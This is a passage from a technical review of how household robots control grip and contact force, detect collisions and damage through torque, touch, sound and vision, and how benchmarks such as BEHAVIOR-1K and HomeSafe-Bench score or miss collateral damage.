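The peak measures can miss or understate knocks. A ten-second attempt at 20 readings a second gives 200 readings, and the peak is the mean of the ten highest. An impact that lasts 0.03 seconds appears in at most one reading.

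### What "gently" changed

The main tests used nine tasks, each of which was to pick up a grocery item, such as butter or a carton of milk, and put it in a basket.

| Training data | Instruction | Success | Average grip force (N) | Peak grip force (N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle at a quarter of full strength | Firmly | 87% | 31.3 | 61.3 |
| | Gently | 79% | 8.5 | 19.9 |
| Gentle at a tenth of full strength | Firmly | 86% | 32.4 | 62.7 |
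| | Gently | 52% | 3.7 | 11.4 |
| The same, with vision only and an open-or-closed gripper | Firmly | 86% | 35.8 | 65.7 |
| | Gently | 87% | 34.6 | 65.0 |

In the quarter-strength setting, "gently" cut the average grip force by 73% and lowered the success rate by 8 points. At a tenth, it cut the force by 89% and lowered the success rate by 34 points, probably because a weaker grip can hold less weight, as with the glass in an earlier section. With a friction coefficient of 0.5, a total squeeze of 8.5 newtons can hold up about 430 grams, and 3.7 newtons only about 190. The simulator's friction may differ, but a grip that weak leaves little margin for a heavy carton or a sudden movement.

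The vision-only model did not change its force. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that gentle handling depends on touch, but the vision-only model also had less control over its gripper. It could only open or close the gripper, which ran at full stiffness during the tests, so it squeezed at full strength whatever the instruction was.

Another experiment separates the causes better. The researchers trained versions of the model with and without touch input, and with and without force targets, meaning that training either did or did not include the error in the predicted forces. These are the results in the tenth-strength setting:

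| Touch input to the policy | Force targets in training | Success, firm / gentle | Average grip force, firm / gentle (N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0% / 0% | 0 / 0 |
| Yes | No | 40% / 1% | 2.9 / 2.0 |
| No | Yes | 82% / 45% | 30.4 / 3.1 |
| Yes | Yes | 86% / 52% | 32.4 / 3.7 |

Force targets improved success on gentle instructions far more than touch input did. Force targets alone raised success from 0% to 45%, and touch input then added 7 points. But when the researchers fed the fingertip forces into a later part of the model, success dropped to 31%, below the version without touch input.

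Without force targets, the model had only the recorded finger openings to copy. This probably explains why the version that also lacked touch applied no grip force, and why the version with touch squeezed with only 3 newtons when instructed to grip firmly. Every version that worked well still needed touch sensors, because the controller used them to reach the target force. The policy could mostly choose that target from the images and the instruction.

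The word "gently" affected how hard the robot squeezed much more than how hard it knocked into things. In the tenth-strength setting, the peak applied force fell only from 6.9 to 5.1 newtons. This is because every replay of a task in the training data moved the arm along the same recorded path and changed only the gripper's settings, so a model trained on that data has no examples of slowing down before it touches something.

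The model also handled its four training words better than new words with similar meanings. When Wu and colleagues tried the new word "lightly", the average grip force was 14.5 newtons, almost four times as high as for "gently". The opposite instruction, "forcefully", gave 18.1 newtons. In two other versions of the model, the gap between "lightly" and "forcefully" was even smaller, with 9.5 and 11.0 newtons in one and 10.6 and 11.8 in the other. Wu and colleagues take these results as a sign of some understanding of new words, but the model seems mostly to have defaulted to a medium grip. An owner who said "lightly" would get a peak grip force of 41 newtons, compared with 11 for "gently".

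All of these results come from simulation. In real use, a robot's fingertips wear down, cartons buckle, and friction changes when an object is wet. Tabero also measures force instead of damage, so its scores don't show whether 8.5 newtons is gentle enough for any particular object. The team is now building a system to record forces and positions on real robots.

### Three designs on real robots

Li and colleagues' ForceVLA2, like Tabero's model, predicts forces as well as movements. The language part of the model receives force information as short text cues, which give the current step of the task and the kind of contact to expect. The part that generates movements receives the raw force readings from the wrist directly. The model moves on to the next step when a progress score is high enough. The score depends on the hand's position, its orientation and the measured force.

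ForceVLA2 was trained on 1,000 demonstrations of five tasks: pressing a bottle, wiping a vase, wiping a board, finding a plate in sand and assembling gears. It succeeded in 66% of trials, compared with 18% for π0 and 31% for π0.5. When π0 was given the force readings with no other change, it succeeded in 17%, which fits the finding that models easily ignore a force sensor. In another test, the researchers suddenly lowered the bottle's base just before the arm reached it. ForceVLA2 followed it down and finished the press, while other models followed slowly and failed to keep stable contact. In wiping and pressing, the other models often kept pushing until the arm overloaded.

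TaF-VLA uses touch sensors in the fingertips and has no force output. To teach the model how touch signals relate to force, Huang and colleagues built a machine that presses identical objects onto a touch sensor and a force sensor at the same time, and collected more than 10 million pairs of readings. They trained an encoder to give similar codes to the touch and force readings in each pair, then attached it to π0.5.

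Over seven tasks, TaF-VLA succeeded in 64.8% of trials and vision-only π0.5 in 37.1%. Two tasks test gentleness directly, because damage counts as failure. When picking up brittle chocolate, TaF-VLA succeeded in 14 of 15 attempts and the vision-only model in 11, so cameras were often enough. When slicing jelly on top of a balloon without bursting it, TaF-VLA succeeded in 8 of 15 attempts and the vision-only model in 2. Huang and colleagues say the robot still fails when the force rises faster than the model can update its plan. They also had a language model rewrite the training instructions to include phrases such as "apply minimal pressure", but they do not report how much these phrases change the force.

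In the third design, the robot learns partly from its own attempts. *ForceRFT* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts with a VLA that already has force input and freezes it. A small additional network reads the wrist sensor about ten times a second and corrects each command by at most 1 millimetre in each direction and half a degree of rotation. With an arm stiffness of 2,000 newtons per metre, a 1-millimetre correction changes the push by 2 newtons. The network initially makes no corrections. It learns by imitating the corrections of a person who takes over when the robot gets stuck, and from a reward of 1 whenever the robot completes the task by itself.

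After 30 minutes of this training per task, the robot inserted a plug in 25 of 30 trials, placed a ring on a peg in 27 and wiped a whiteboard clean in 11. The frozen VLA alone succeeded in 12, 17 and 4 trials, and imitating the human corrections without the reward led to 19, 22 and 8 successes. When Wang and colleagues removed the wrist readings from the small network, successful plug insertions dropped from 25 to 19, even though the frozen VLA still received those readings. The VLA plans several movements at a time, so its force reading is out of date by the time the later ones begin.

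| Design | Where force enters | What it predicts | Trials per task | Success, compared with a model without force input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForceVLA2 | Text cues and raw wrist readings | Movements and forces | 20, on five tasks | 66% against 18% (π0) |
| TaF-VLA | Touch encoder matched to measured forces | Movements | 15, on seven tasks | 65% against 37% (π0.5) |
| ForceRFT | The VLA and a small correcting network | Movements and small corrections | 30, on three tasks | 70% against 21% (SmolVLA) |

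The percentages can't be used to rank the designs, because each team chose its own tasks, but they do show that force information can make contact tasks more reliable on real hardware. They are weaker evidence about gentleness. An attempt fails if a balloon bursts or the arm overloads, so training for success also teaches some restraint. But a robot can usually put a carton in a basket just as well with far too much force, so, as with the slammed door, someone has to ask for gentleness separately.

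### Writing a force into the reward

In reinforcement learning, a designer can teach a robot how hard to push or grip by rewarding it for using the right force. Shibata, Amaya and colleagues did this in *VLM-Guided Contact Retargeting and Generative Partner Modeling for Humanoid-Human Interaction* (2026), with a Unitree G1 humanoid that hugs people, shakes hands, links arms, pats backs and gives high-fives. Their system, REACT, starts from motion recordings of two people. It uses a vision-language model to mark when they deliberately touch, then trains a policy on the interaction in simulation.

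One part of the reward depends on the contact force *F* at each point where the recording calls for a touch. The policy receives the full reward of 1 if the force lies between 5 and 50 newtons. Outside this band the reward is

exp(−0.5 × (5 − *F*)) for a force below 5 newtons

exp(−0.05 × (*F* − 50)) for a force above 50 newtons

Where the recording calls for no touch, any force above 5 newtons earns −0.005*F*. These formulas give the following values:

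| Contact force (N) | Reward for an intended touch | Reward for an unintended touch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 0 |
| 20 | 1 | −0.10 |
| 60 | 0.61 | −0.30 |
| 100 | 0.08 | −0.50 |
| 200 | less than 0.01 | −1.00 |

The lower limit gives the robot a reason to make contact. In ContactRL, described earlier, the force term was highest with no contact, so a separate bonus had to draw the robot towards the person's hand. A handshake needs some pressure, and a band builds in that requirement directly.

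Shibata and colleagues give no reason for the band's lower or upper limit in their description of the reward, so the band amounts to a designer's guess at what is comfortable. The upper limit is at least below ISO's sustained limit of 65 newtons for the face. The same band applies to the robot's wrists, elbows and shoulders, whichever part of the person they touch.

The policy also keeps most of its reward when it hugs someone far too hard, as long as it touches the right place. Too much force on an intended touch loses the force reward for that touch but never brings a penalty. The force reward has a weight of 0.5, while the reward for touching the right place has a weight of 5 and is given in full at any force well above 1 newton.

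The real robot can't check whether its force stays within the band. Force appears only in the reward during simulated practice, and the policy on the robot receives only depth images and the state of the robot's joints. If a real person is closer, stiffer or heavier than the simulated one, the learned movement will produce a different force. The policy can't measure that force to correct it, so the controller's compliance has to compensate.

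Shibata and colleagues measured whether the robot touched people in the right places. In simulation, their contact rewards raised the share of correct contacts during hugs from 31% to 53%, but the researchers did not test the force band separately from the other changes. On the real robot, 31 of 50 interactions succeeded. The results show that a humanoid can learn to hug from recordings of people, but how hard it squeezes remains unknown.

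### What a gentler grip costs

In Tabero's quarter-strength setting, "gently" led to 8 more failures per 100 attempts. If a failed attempt is as bad as a broken object, the gentle grip is worth using only for objects that the firm grip would break more than 8 times in 100, which may include a ripe peach but not a tin of soup. At a tenth of full strength, the threshold is 34 in 100.

Some of the failures at low force are avoidable. When Wu and colleagues replayed the grocery demonstrations, the replays succeeded 87% of the time at a quarter of full strength and 84% at full strength, so the policy's lower success at a quarter strength may be due more to imperfect learning than to a physical limit. The minimum force needed also differed between items. At a tenth of full strength, replays succeeded 90% of the time for one item but only 26% for another. A robot that chose the lowest reliable force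 for each object would drop fewer of them than one that used the same gentle setting for everything.

Tabero's model doesn't look for that force, because it imitates demonstrations whose strength the researchers fixed in advance. Wu and colleagues suggest reinforcement learning as a way to balance gentleness and success. A simple version would subtract a penalty for force from the reward:

reward = success rate − *c* × average grip force

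In their own results, the best strategy depends heavily on *c*. The firm grip scores best when *c* is below about 0.0035 per newton, the quarter-strength grip from there to about 0.056, and the tenth-strength grip from 0.056 to 0.14, even though it fails almost half the time. Above 0.14, the robot scores best by leaving the groceries on the table. The right value of *c* for the peach would make the robot needlessly careful with the tin, so a single penalty can't produce the right grip for every object.

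## Sensing contact, obstruction and damage

However a robot chooses its force, it needs to know whether it has touched something, whether the task required that contact, and whether the contact caused any harm. When a robot puts a glass on a table, contact is expected, but the force measured at its wrist may look much the same whether or not the glass cracks. Researchers have worked on detecting contact for decades, but far less on detecting damage.

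### Feeling contact through the joints

An arm can detect a touch without a sensor at the point of contact. A model of the arm predicts the torque its joints need to hold up its weight and produce the observed motion. If the motors supply a different torque, something outside the arm must account for the difference:

*τ*<sub>external</sub> = (*Ma* + *c* + *g*) − *τ*<sub>motor</sub>

Here *M* is the arm's inertia about its joints, *a* the joint acceleration, *c* the effect of the joints' speeds on each other and *g* the torque due to gravity. *Proprioceptive Robot Collision Detection through Gaussian Process Regression* (2019) explains that the result is never exactly zero, because both the model and the measurements contain errors. Engineers therefore let the robot move without touching anything, measure how large the result gets, and use that to set a threshold.

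Acceleration is hard to measure cleanly, so many robots use a momentum observer instead. It tracks the momentum *p* that the arm should have, given its motors and its weight, and compares this with the actual momentum:

*r* = *K* [*p*(*t*) − *p*(0) − ∫ (*τ*<sub>motor</sub> + *C*ᵀ*v* − *g* + *r*) d*t*]

In this formula *v* is the joint speed, *C* is the matrix behind the term *c* above, and *K* is a gain that the engineer chooses. With an exact model, the output *r* follows the external torque after a short lag. If someone suddenly leans on the arm, then

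*r*(*t*) = *τ*<sub>external</sub> (1 − e<sup>−*Kt*</sup>)

With a gain of 50 per second, *r* reaches half the true value after 14 milliseconds and 95% after 60 milliseconds. A higher gain shortens the lag but amplifies sensor noise, and *Fast Contact Detection via Fusion of Joint and Inertial Sensors* (2025) warns that extreme values cause false alarms.

*Towards Human-Robot Collaboration with Parallel Robots* (2023) gives measurements for a parallel robot, the multi-legged type mentioned earlier. With a threshold of 12 newtons, the robot took 9 to 58 milliseconds to detect that it had hit or clamped a flexible traffic cone. In one collision at up to 0.9 metres per second, the force peaked at 80 newtons. This threshold is high for housework. Some kitchen cabinets open with less than 5 newtons, so an arm with the same threshold could push one open without detecting contact.

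The pattern of torques across the joints also shows roughly where the contact is. According to *Real Time Collision Detection and Identification for Robotic Manipulators* (2018), only the joints between the base and the point of contact register an external torque, so a blow to the forearm shows up at the shoulder and elbow but not at the wrist. Finding the exact spot is harder. *Contact Sensing via Joint Torque Sensors and a Force/Torque Sensor* (2025) points out that a push on a two-joint limb that moves in a plane has three unknowns (two components of force and a position), but the joints provide only two measurements. *Collision Isolation and Identification Using Proprioceptive Sensing for Parallel Robots* (2023) avoids this problem by assuming that the force acts at right angles to the limb. Its estimates were off by at most 3 centimetres and 4 newtons after 50 milliseconds.

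### Skin, fingertips and microphones

Tactile sensors measure contact where it happens, so the robot doesn't have to subtract the arm's own motion. Shan and colleagues distinguish sensors that map steady pressure from those that detect brief events, such as the vibration when an object starts to slip. A common fingertip design uses a camera to film the back of a soft membrane and infers the contact from how it deforms. These fingertips capture fine detail, but they can't react faster than the camera's frame rate.

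| Sensing method | Typical delay | Smallest force | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint torques (the robot with the 12-newton threshold) | 9–58 ms | 12 N | Light touches |
| Pressure-sensitive fabric (the G1 humanoid described earlier) | Up to 5 ms | Depends on the chosen threshold | Any part of the body without fabric |
| Camera-based fingertip | Up to 17 ms between pictures at 60 per second | Usually well below 1 N | Everything except the fingertip |
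| Microphone | About 12 ms for a short stretch of sound | No fixed value, since it needs an audible impact | Slow, silent contact |

Combining methods covers some of these gaps. The robot hand in *Steerable and Reactive Grasping Through Modular Design with a Three-Point Interface* (2026) counts a finger as touching if either its joint torques or its touch sensor indicates contact. This rule misses fewer contacts than either signal alone, but it gives a false alarm whenever either one does.

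Padding can delay detection, as the earlier tests with airtight cushions suggested. *Intelligent Collision Management in Dynamic Environments for Human-Centered Robots* (2017) describes a bumper held fully extended by a magnetic lock. The lock allows earlier detection, and the bumper still reduces the maximum force. A design like this would suit a household robot's wheeled base.

### Telling intended from unintended contact

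A robot wiping a table continuously measures force from the table. To detect a person's hand on its arm, it has to subtract the force that wiping should produce from the force it measures.

Lippi, Gillini and colleagues (2021), in *A Data-Driven Approach for Contact Detection, Classification and Reaction*, did this with a seven-joint Kinova arm. The arm wiped a table five times while nobody touched the arm, and a statistical model learned the usual force at each moment of the task. During later wiping, the system subtracted this expected force from the total external force. One neural network then detected whether a person was touching the arm, and another classified the contact as intentional or accidental. A camera tracked the person's body to find the point of contact.

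The robot's response depended on the type of contact. If the person deliberately grasped the hand, they could guide the arm. If they pushed elsewhere on the arm, it changed its posture while the hand continued its task. After an accidental collision, the arm moved to about 40 centimetres from the person.

The networks were trained on data from one person. On that person's later contacts, they classified touch correctly in 94% of samples and intention in 89%. For four new people, the figures fell to 89% and 82%. The more dangerous error was labelling accidental contact as deliberate, which happened in more than a quarter of the accidental samples from the new people. A robot that makes this mistake may yield to the person's push instead of moving away. Lippi and colleagues attribute some of the errors to the first moments of a contact, before the networks have enough data. In one demonstration,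 recognition took up to a second, and a collision's first force peak is over long before that.

Other systems distinguish collisions from deliberate touch by how quickly the force changes. *Multimodal Contact Detection using Auditory and Force Features for Reliable Object Placing* (Maldonado, Bozcuoğlu and Zetzsche, 2020) reviews this work and explains that force rises faster in a collision, so a simple filter can separate the two. That helps with sudden knocks, but if a door closes slowly on someone's hand, the force builds up gradually, much as it does when a person guides the arm on purpose.

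A robot should also distinguish a collision from clamping, in which it has trapped part of a person. Pulling back makes sense after a collision but can tighten the grip on a trapped hand. The classifier in *Safe Collision and Clamping Reaction for Parallel Robots During Human-Robot Collaboration* was right in 80% of clamping cases and 85% of collisions. In *Quantifying Uncertainties of Contact Classifications in a Human-Robot Collaboration with Parallel Robots*, Mohammad, Muscheid and colleagues (2023) add a third response for uncertain cases. The robot retracts after a clear collision and opens the joint after clear clamping. If the type of contact is uncertain, it goes limp, supporting only its own weight, so that the person can push it away.

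### A door that stops halfway

Suppose the robot is pushing open the 20-kilogram door from earlier sections with a force of 3 newtons, and the door stops moving. A safety latch, a bunched-up rug or a child could be blocking it.

To notice that a door is blocked, the robot needs to know how much force the door normally takes. *PhysVLMM* (Ghosh, 2026) builds a map of a home that stores this force for each door and drawer. One measured pull also updates the estimates for similar parts nearby, which reduced the typical error for untouched parts from 56% to 42% in tests on recordings from real homes. With an error of that size, a drawer estimated to need 10 newtons may take 7 to 14 without being blocked, so the robot's alarm has to allow for that range. The video-based estimates of Mohiuddin and colleagues raise the same problem. An estimate that is too high can hide pressure on someone's fingers,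 and one that is too low makes an unobstructed door seem blocked.

Once the door has stopped, the robot can learn little from the force about what stopped it. Suppose the arm has a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre and the door has pinned a child's shin against a wall. Using ISO's stiffness for an adult's lower leg, a force of 20 newtons compresses the shin by about 0.3 millimetres. A steel latch would hardly compress, but the play in the hinges and the bending of the arm hide a difference of 0.3 millimetres. The arm's softness makes the contact gentler, but it also makes the shin hard to distinguish from steel.

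| Cause | What the arm may measure | Other evidence | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latch or safety chain | A sudden stop at the same opening each time | The latch itself, or the position of the handle | Ease off and check the latch |
| Rug | Drag that rises gradually | Folds at the foot of the door | Ease off and flatten the rug |
| Child | Either of these patterns, or a force that varies | A voice, movement, or fingers at the edge | Ease off, stay still and call for an adult |

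Pushing harder on a blocked door is especially risky because the door acts as a lever. A 20-newton push at a handle 70 centimetres from the hinges produces 14 newton-metres of torque. An obstruction 20 centimetres from the hinges then receives 70 newtons, and a finger in the gap 2 centimetres from the hinges receives 700 newtons. A robot that limits the force of its hand can therefore still press on a person with a much larger force.

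*SwipeBot* (2023) describes a mobile robot that, when it can't drive around a movable obstacle, slowly pushes it until the path is clear or the motor current reaches a limit. This works for a cardboard box, but a robot in a home should first check that the obstacle is something it can safely push.

Waiting can help a robot tell what it has run into, since a child may move away while a rug will not. But the robot has to stop pressing first, because a steady force would keep the child pinned.

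The robot can look for an obstruction by putting questions to a vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text. *Robot Planning and Situation Handling with Active Perception* (2026) lists suitable questions, such as whether one object blocks access to another, and gives five wordings of each. In *A Behavior Architecture for Fast Humanoid Robot Door Traversals* (2024), a humanoid identified a recycling bin in front of a door, pushed it aside and then opened the door. That bin was on the robot's side, but a door hides a child on the far side, so the robot may have to look through the gap, use a camera elsewhere in the home or ask aloud.

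Whether the robot should look before pushing depends on how bad the worst case is. Suppose looking takes 10 seconds and a family would accept 1,000 hours of delays to prevent one crushed hand. The robot should then look first unless the chance of a hand behind the door is below about 1 in 360,000. None of the classifiers above comes close to that reliability, so looking is nearly always worth the time.

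Ghosh's system is useful in such cases because it answers "yes" or "no" to a proposed pull only when the estimated risk is low enough, and otherwise reports insufficient evidence. However, its model excludes latches, and it checks for collisions against an earlier scan of the room, so it would miss a toddler who arrived after the scan.

### Listening for contact and damage

Sound can reveal an impact quickly. Maldonado and colleagues had a Toyota household robot with a microphone in its head and a force sensor in its wrist put a glass on a table 60 times. In 40 of the trials, the experimenter hit the table or the robot's hand to create misleading noises. A classifier that combined sound with changes in force detected the contact with 99.94% accuracy.

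That figure probably overstates how well the method works, because all the trials used the same task and the researchers seem to have divided individual moments, rather than whole trials, between training and testing. The experiment still shows why combining force and sound helps. The force signal looked similar when the glass touched the table and when the arm started back up, but the sound was different. The method detects only contact, so it would not distinguish a gentle landing from one that chipped the glass's base.

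Active acoustic sensing, in which one finger sends a vibration through the object and the other records what arrives, can reveal more about the object. Objects vibrate most readily at certain frequencies, called resonances, which depend on their material, shape and internal structure. Lu and Culbertson (2023), in *Active Acoustic Sensing for Robot Manipulation*, built such a sensor for about $15. They note that vision and touch alone can't find internal cracks, but their experiments tested recognising objects and grasp positions, not finding cracks.

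In *VibeCheck*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2025) used one-second sweeps from 20 hertz to 20 kilohertz. Their gripper told nine rods apart with 100% accuracy, even on new surfaces and at new angles. It also recognised how a rod was touching the edge of a hole, with 95% accuracy in positions it had trained on and 73% in positions between them. A robot used these signals as its only feedback to insert a peg.

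Weber, Wienert and colleagues (2026), in *Acoustic Sensing for Universal Jamming Grippers*, put a speaker and a microphone inside a soft gripper filled with plastic balls. The gripper identified 16 everyday objects with 85.6% accuracy. It also identified the material of 8-centimetre spheres 90% of the time, but its accuracy with 3-centimetre spheres was little better than chance.

In principle, the same signals could reveal a crack. *A Survey on World Models Grounded in Acoustic Physical Information* (Chen, Chang and colleagues, 2025) explains that a flaw changes an object's stiffness and mass distribution, which shifts its resonances. Industrial inspectors already use this to find defects. For a simple object of stiffness *k* and mass *m*, the resonant frequency is proportional to √(*k*/*m*), so a crack that reduces the stiffness by 2% lowers the frequency by about 1%. A tone at 5,000 hertz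 would fall by about 50 hertz, the spacing between the frequencies that Lu and Culbertson's sensor compares.

The method needs a reference recording of the object from before it was damaged. Zhang and colleagues found that changing the surface under a rod can shift its resonances slightly, and a glass would also sound different with more water in it. A household robot could therefore record each glass when empty, always held in the same way, then record it again after a hard knock and compare the two. None of these three teams tested a damaged object.

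### SAFE: detecting slip and fracture

In *SAFE*, Wang, Kamat and Bhansali (2026) attached two thin films to one finger of a soft gripper to detect slip and damage. The films generate a voltage when they vibrate. The added hardware cost $84, compared with $355 to $510 for two commercial touch sensors. A classifier labels the state as normal, slip or fracture about 100 times a second, using the last half-second of vibration along with the motor's current and position.

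To collect examples of fracture, the researchers squeezed eggshells and potato chips until they broke, and used high-speed video to mark the moment. Examples of slip came from soap bottles, paper cups and water bottles that the gripper held too loosely. In tests on grasps left out of training, the results were:

| Event | Share of events detected | Share of alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
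| Slip | 91% | 92% |
| Fracture | 90% | 81% |

The classifier almost never confused slip with fracture, which matters because they call for opposite responses. When it used only the motor signals, without the vibration films, its F1 score for fracture (which balances the two columns above) dropped from 0.85 to 0.58.

The robot used the classifier to find a suitable grip:

1. It closes the gripper with a small current until it touches the object, then tries a short lift.
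2. If the object slips, the robot puts it back, loosens its grip slightly and closes again with 1.2 times the previous current.
3. If something cracks during this step, the robot abandons the attempt.
4. Once the object is in the air, the robot tightens slightly after a slip and loosens slightly after a crack, because letting go would drop it.

The method succeeded in 42 of 46 trials, compared with 33 for a fixed weak grip and 28 for a fixed strong one. The strong grip broke every eggshell, and the weak grip dropped every soap bottle. On three types of object not used in training, the method succeeded in 42 of 51 trials. It can be slow, though, and needed 13 test lifts for one soapy glass beaker.

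About 6% of the normal half-second samples triggered a false fracture alarm. If that rate applied independently to each half-second of a ten-second carry, the robot would have a 69% chance of at least one false alarm. The rate in ordinary use is probably lower, because most of those samples came from recordings in which the gripper was made to crush something.

Wang and colleagues state that detection can only stop the robot from squeezing further, not prevent the first crack. They judged damage by eye, so a hairline crack could have counted as a success. Eggshells and chips break noisily, but a plastic tub that slowly bends out of shape may make no sound.

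### Looking for damage

Cameras can detect damage that made no noise or happened earlier. A robot could photograph a worktop from the same position before and after a chore, then compare the pictures to tell new scratches from old ones. Shadows, moved objects and changes in lighting would also produce differences, so the robot would still have to work out which differences were damage.

Vision-language models can do some of that interpretation. *SELU* (2024) gives an example in which a model correctly judged from an image of a simulated kitchen that a mug was broken, citing missing and scattered pieces. Breaking the mug was the task, so the model was checking for a specific outcome. Spotting an unexpected chipped mug among thirty intact ones would be harder.

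A robot also needs a close view to detect small damage. From a metre away, a camera with a 60-degree field of view and 1,920 pixels across covers about 0.6 millimetres per pixel. A scratch 0.3 millimetres wide is only half a pixel wide and is easy to miss. From 20 centimetres, the same scratch is two or three pixels wide.

A robot can use touch to check possible damage detected by its camera. *Robotic surface exploration with vision and tactile sensing for cracks detection* (Palermo, Omarali and colleagues, 2023) describes a system in which a camera finds possible cracks in a surface and a fibre-optic finger then runs along them. Adding the finger improved on the results from vision alone and helped to measure the cracks' geometry. A household robot might check a knocked tile this way, but would probably not check every surface it touches.

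*Multimodal Detection and Identification of Robot Manipulation Failures* (2023) uses several on-board sensors to detect and classify failures in tabletop tasks such as pouring. A failure here means any unexpected outcome, with or without damage. The simulator in *OopsieVerse* (2026) calculates damage from impacts, squeezing, pulling, heat and spilled water. It can do this because, unlike a real robot, it has access to every force and temperature in the simulated room.

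| Work | What it senses | Does it detect damage? |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues (SAFE) | Vibration in a finger, motor signals | Yes, fracture as it happens |
| Palermo and colleagues | Camera, then a fibre-optic finger | Yes, existing surface cracks |
| *SELU* | Camera image | Yes, in an example with an obviously broken mug |
| Maldonado and colleagues | Sound and wrist force | No, only contact |
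| Zhang and colleagues (VibeCheck) | Vibration sent through the object | No, only object type, position and contact |
| Weber and colleagues | Sound inside a soft gripper | No, only object type, size, angle and material |

### HomeSafe-Bench: warning before the accident

Ideally, a robot would recognise a dangerous action before any harm occurs. *HomeSafe-Bench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests whether vision-language models can do this, using 438 videos of household robots about to cause an accident, such as knocking over a chair or heating a sealed container in a microwave. Some come from a physics simulator and others from a video-generating model. One category covers damage to the home rather than injury.

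People marked when each action first headed towards danger and when harm became very likely. A warning earns the full 100 points if it falls between the first moment and 0.2 seconds before the second. Later warnings earn less.

| System | Videos flagged as dangerous | Warned too early | Warned in the best window | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 97% | 54% | 22% | 28.4 |
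| HD-Guard | 87% | 25% | 15% | 24.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 75% | 38% | 14% | 21.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 94% | 67% | 15% | 18.4 |

Every video contains a hazard, so a model that always raised the alarm would flag 100% of them. The high rates in the second column therefore mean little without the timing. In more than half the videos, a robot using the best-scoring model would have stopped before anything dangerous began. Today's best models would probably score higher than GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, which are now well behind them.

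Before they settled their differences, pairs of annotators disagreed by an average of 1.1 seconds about when an action first became dangerous, so some warnings that count as too early may have been reasonable.

The models did worst on minor hazards, the ones most relevant to manner. In the least severe cases, GPT-5.1 failed to mention a key object 48% of the time. The models also received images only 448 pixels wide. With the 60-degree camera from the earlier example, each pixel would cover 2.6 millimetres at a distance of one metre, which is far too coarse to show scratches.

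Pu and colleagues designed HD-Guard, in which a small, fast model labels each frame green, yellow or red. Red stops the robot and sounds an alarm, while yellow sends recent frames to a larger model that reasons about the physics. In one video, HD-Guard stopped a robot 2.3 seconds before a collision with a chair became unavoidable. In another, a robot was about to put frozen food into hot oil, and the alarm came just too late. The larger model sees only the last few frames, so it missed ice crystals that had fallen from the food earlier.

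The average delay was 3.1 seconds. A door edge moving at a gentle 0.25 metres per second travels 78 centimetres in that time. Pu and colleagues argue that HD-Guard makes up for much of the delay by warning about 2.4 seconds early, but this works only if accidents develop at the expected pace. A monitor like this could warn about a sealed container before it reaches the microwave, but detecting contact with a hand requires the much faster sensors described above.

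The similarly named *HomeSafeBench* (2025) instead tests whether a model can move through a simulated home and find existing hazards. A human inspector reached an F1 score of 98% on part of the test, and the best model about 35%.

### What escapes the sensors

Some damage is not apparent when it happens. A knock can start a crack inside a ceramic dish that opens only weeks later, in the oven. If the robot recorded nothing unusual about the knock, nobody will connect the two events.

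Slow wear is easy to miss because each step is too small to detect. A robot that pulls a drawer slightly sideways might wear a hundredth of a millimetre off the runner each time. Comparing one day with the next would show no change, but after 300 uses the runner would have lost 3 millimetres. To notice this, the robot has to keep old measurements and compare new ones with them. If it updates the expected force after every use, that force will rise with the friction and the robot will miss the change.

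A robot can also cause damage out of its sight. When a door handle makes a hole in the wall, the open door hides the hole from a robot standing in the doorway. A dislodged pipe may drip inside a cupboard long after the robot has left. Better image recognition won't help if the camera never points at the damage, so the robot needs to go back and check places where its actions could have caused some.

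### What to do after detecting damage

The robot should first stop whatever is making the damage worse. That may mean keeping hold of the object, as with the pan of hot oil earlier. A robot carrying a cracked cup of hot tea should loosen its grip slightly, as SAFE's robot does after a crack in mid-air, but not let go.

The robot then has to make the situation safe. It should put the cup in the sink or on a stable surface away from people. If a glass has shattered on the floor, the robot can stay nearby and warn people, but it shouldn't roll through the pieces and spread them. It shouldn't wash or reuse a dish that may be cracked, or resume its original plan just because the next step is still possible.

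Finally, the robot should tell the owner what it was doing, what it detected and how sure it is, and keep the images and force readings from before and after the event. It should report even doubtful detections. About one in five of SAFE's fracture alarms was false, so after an alarm the robot should ask someone to look at the glass rather than throw it away.

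## Counting and penalising damage that the task does not mention

Detecting a cracked glass makes a robot more careful only if the crack counts against it, either in the tests that developers use to compare policies or in the reward that trains them. Most household tests ignore such damage because they check only where things are when the robot stops.

### What a final-state score rewards

BEHAVIOR-1K is a simulated benchmark of 1,000 household activities. Each activity has sub-goals, such as "the jar is in the cabinet" and "the cabinet is closed". A robot's partial score, Q, is the share of these sub-goals met at the end.

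Q has the same fault as the reward for an opened door in the first section. A robot that knocks a chair over and drops a plate on the way still scores 1 if every plate ends up in the cabinet. If the test also has a time limit, developers who keep the higher-scoring version of a policy may end up favouring haste.

*How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (Rasouli, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which Huawei's research laboratory in Canada released in April, examines how much this hides. It covers the top two policies from a 2025 competition that used 50 of the activities, each with 10 starting arrangements. The winner came from a team called the Robot Learning Collective (RLC), and the runner-up was Comet. Both build on π0.5.

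Eight robotics experts divided up 500 recordings of RLC's policy, noted why the robot missed sub-goals, and sorted the causes into ten categories. Three cover misunderstandings, where the robot mixed up tasks, objects or the order of steps. Six cover movement and handling: navigation, collisions, grasping, carrying, placing, and skills such as opening a door. In the last, the robot stopped partway.

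Failed grasps affected the most tasks, often because the robot misjudged depth or had to slide a flat object to the edge of a table before picking it up. Collisions were also common, almost always with something the robot was not handling at the time, such as furniture or a container. The rooms were fairly empty and most of the objects in them belonged to the task, so clutter doesn't explain the collisions. The robot also made stranger errors, such as putting a chicken on the shoe rack and a shoe in the fridge.

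### Scores that subtract for damage

Rasouli and colleagues propose two stricter versions of the score. Let *g*<sub>*i*</sub> be 1 if sub-goal *i* holds at the end and 0 otherwise, with *N* sub-goals in total. Then

Q = (1/*N*) Σ *g*<sub>*i*</sub>

sQ = (1/*N*) Σ *g*<sub>*i*</sub> *p*<sub>*i*</sub> *h*<sub>*i*</sub>

seQ = (Σ *g*<sub>*i*</sub> *p*<sub>*i*</sub> *h*<sub>*i*</sub> + Σ *s*<sub>*j*</sub>) / (*N* + *M*)

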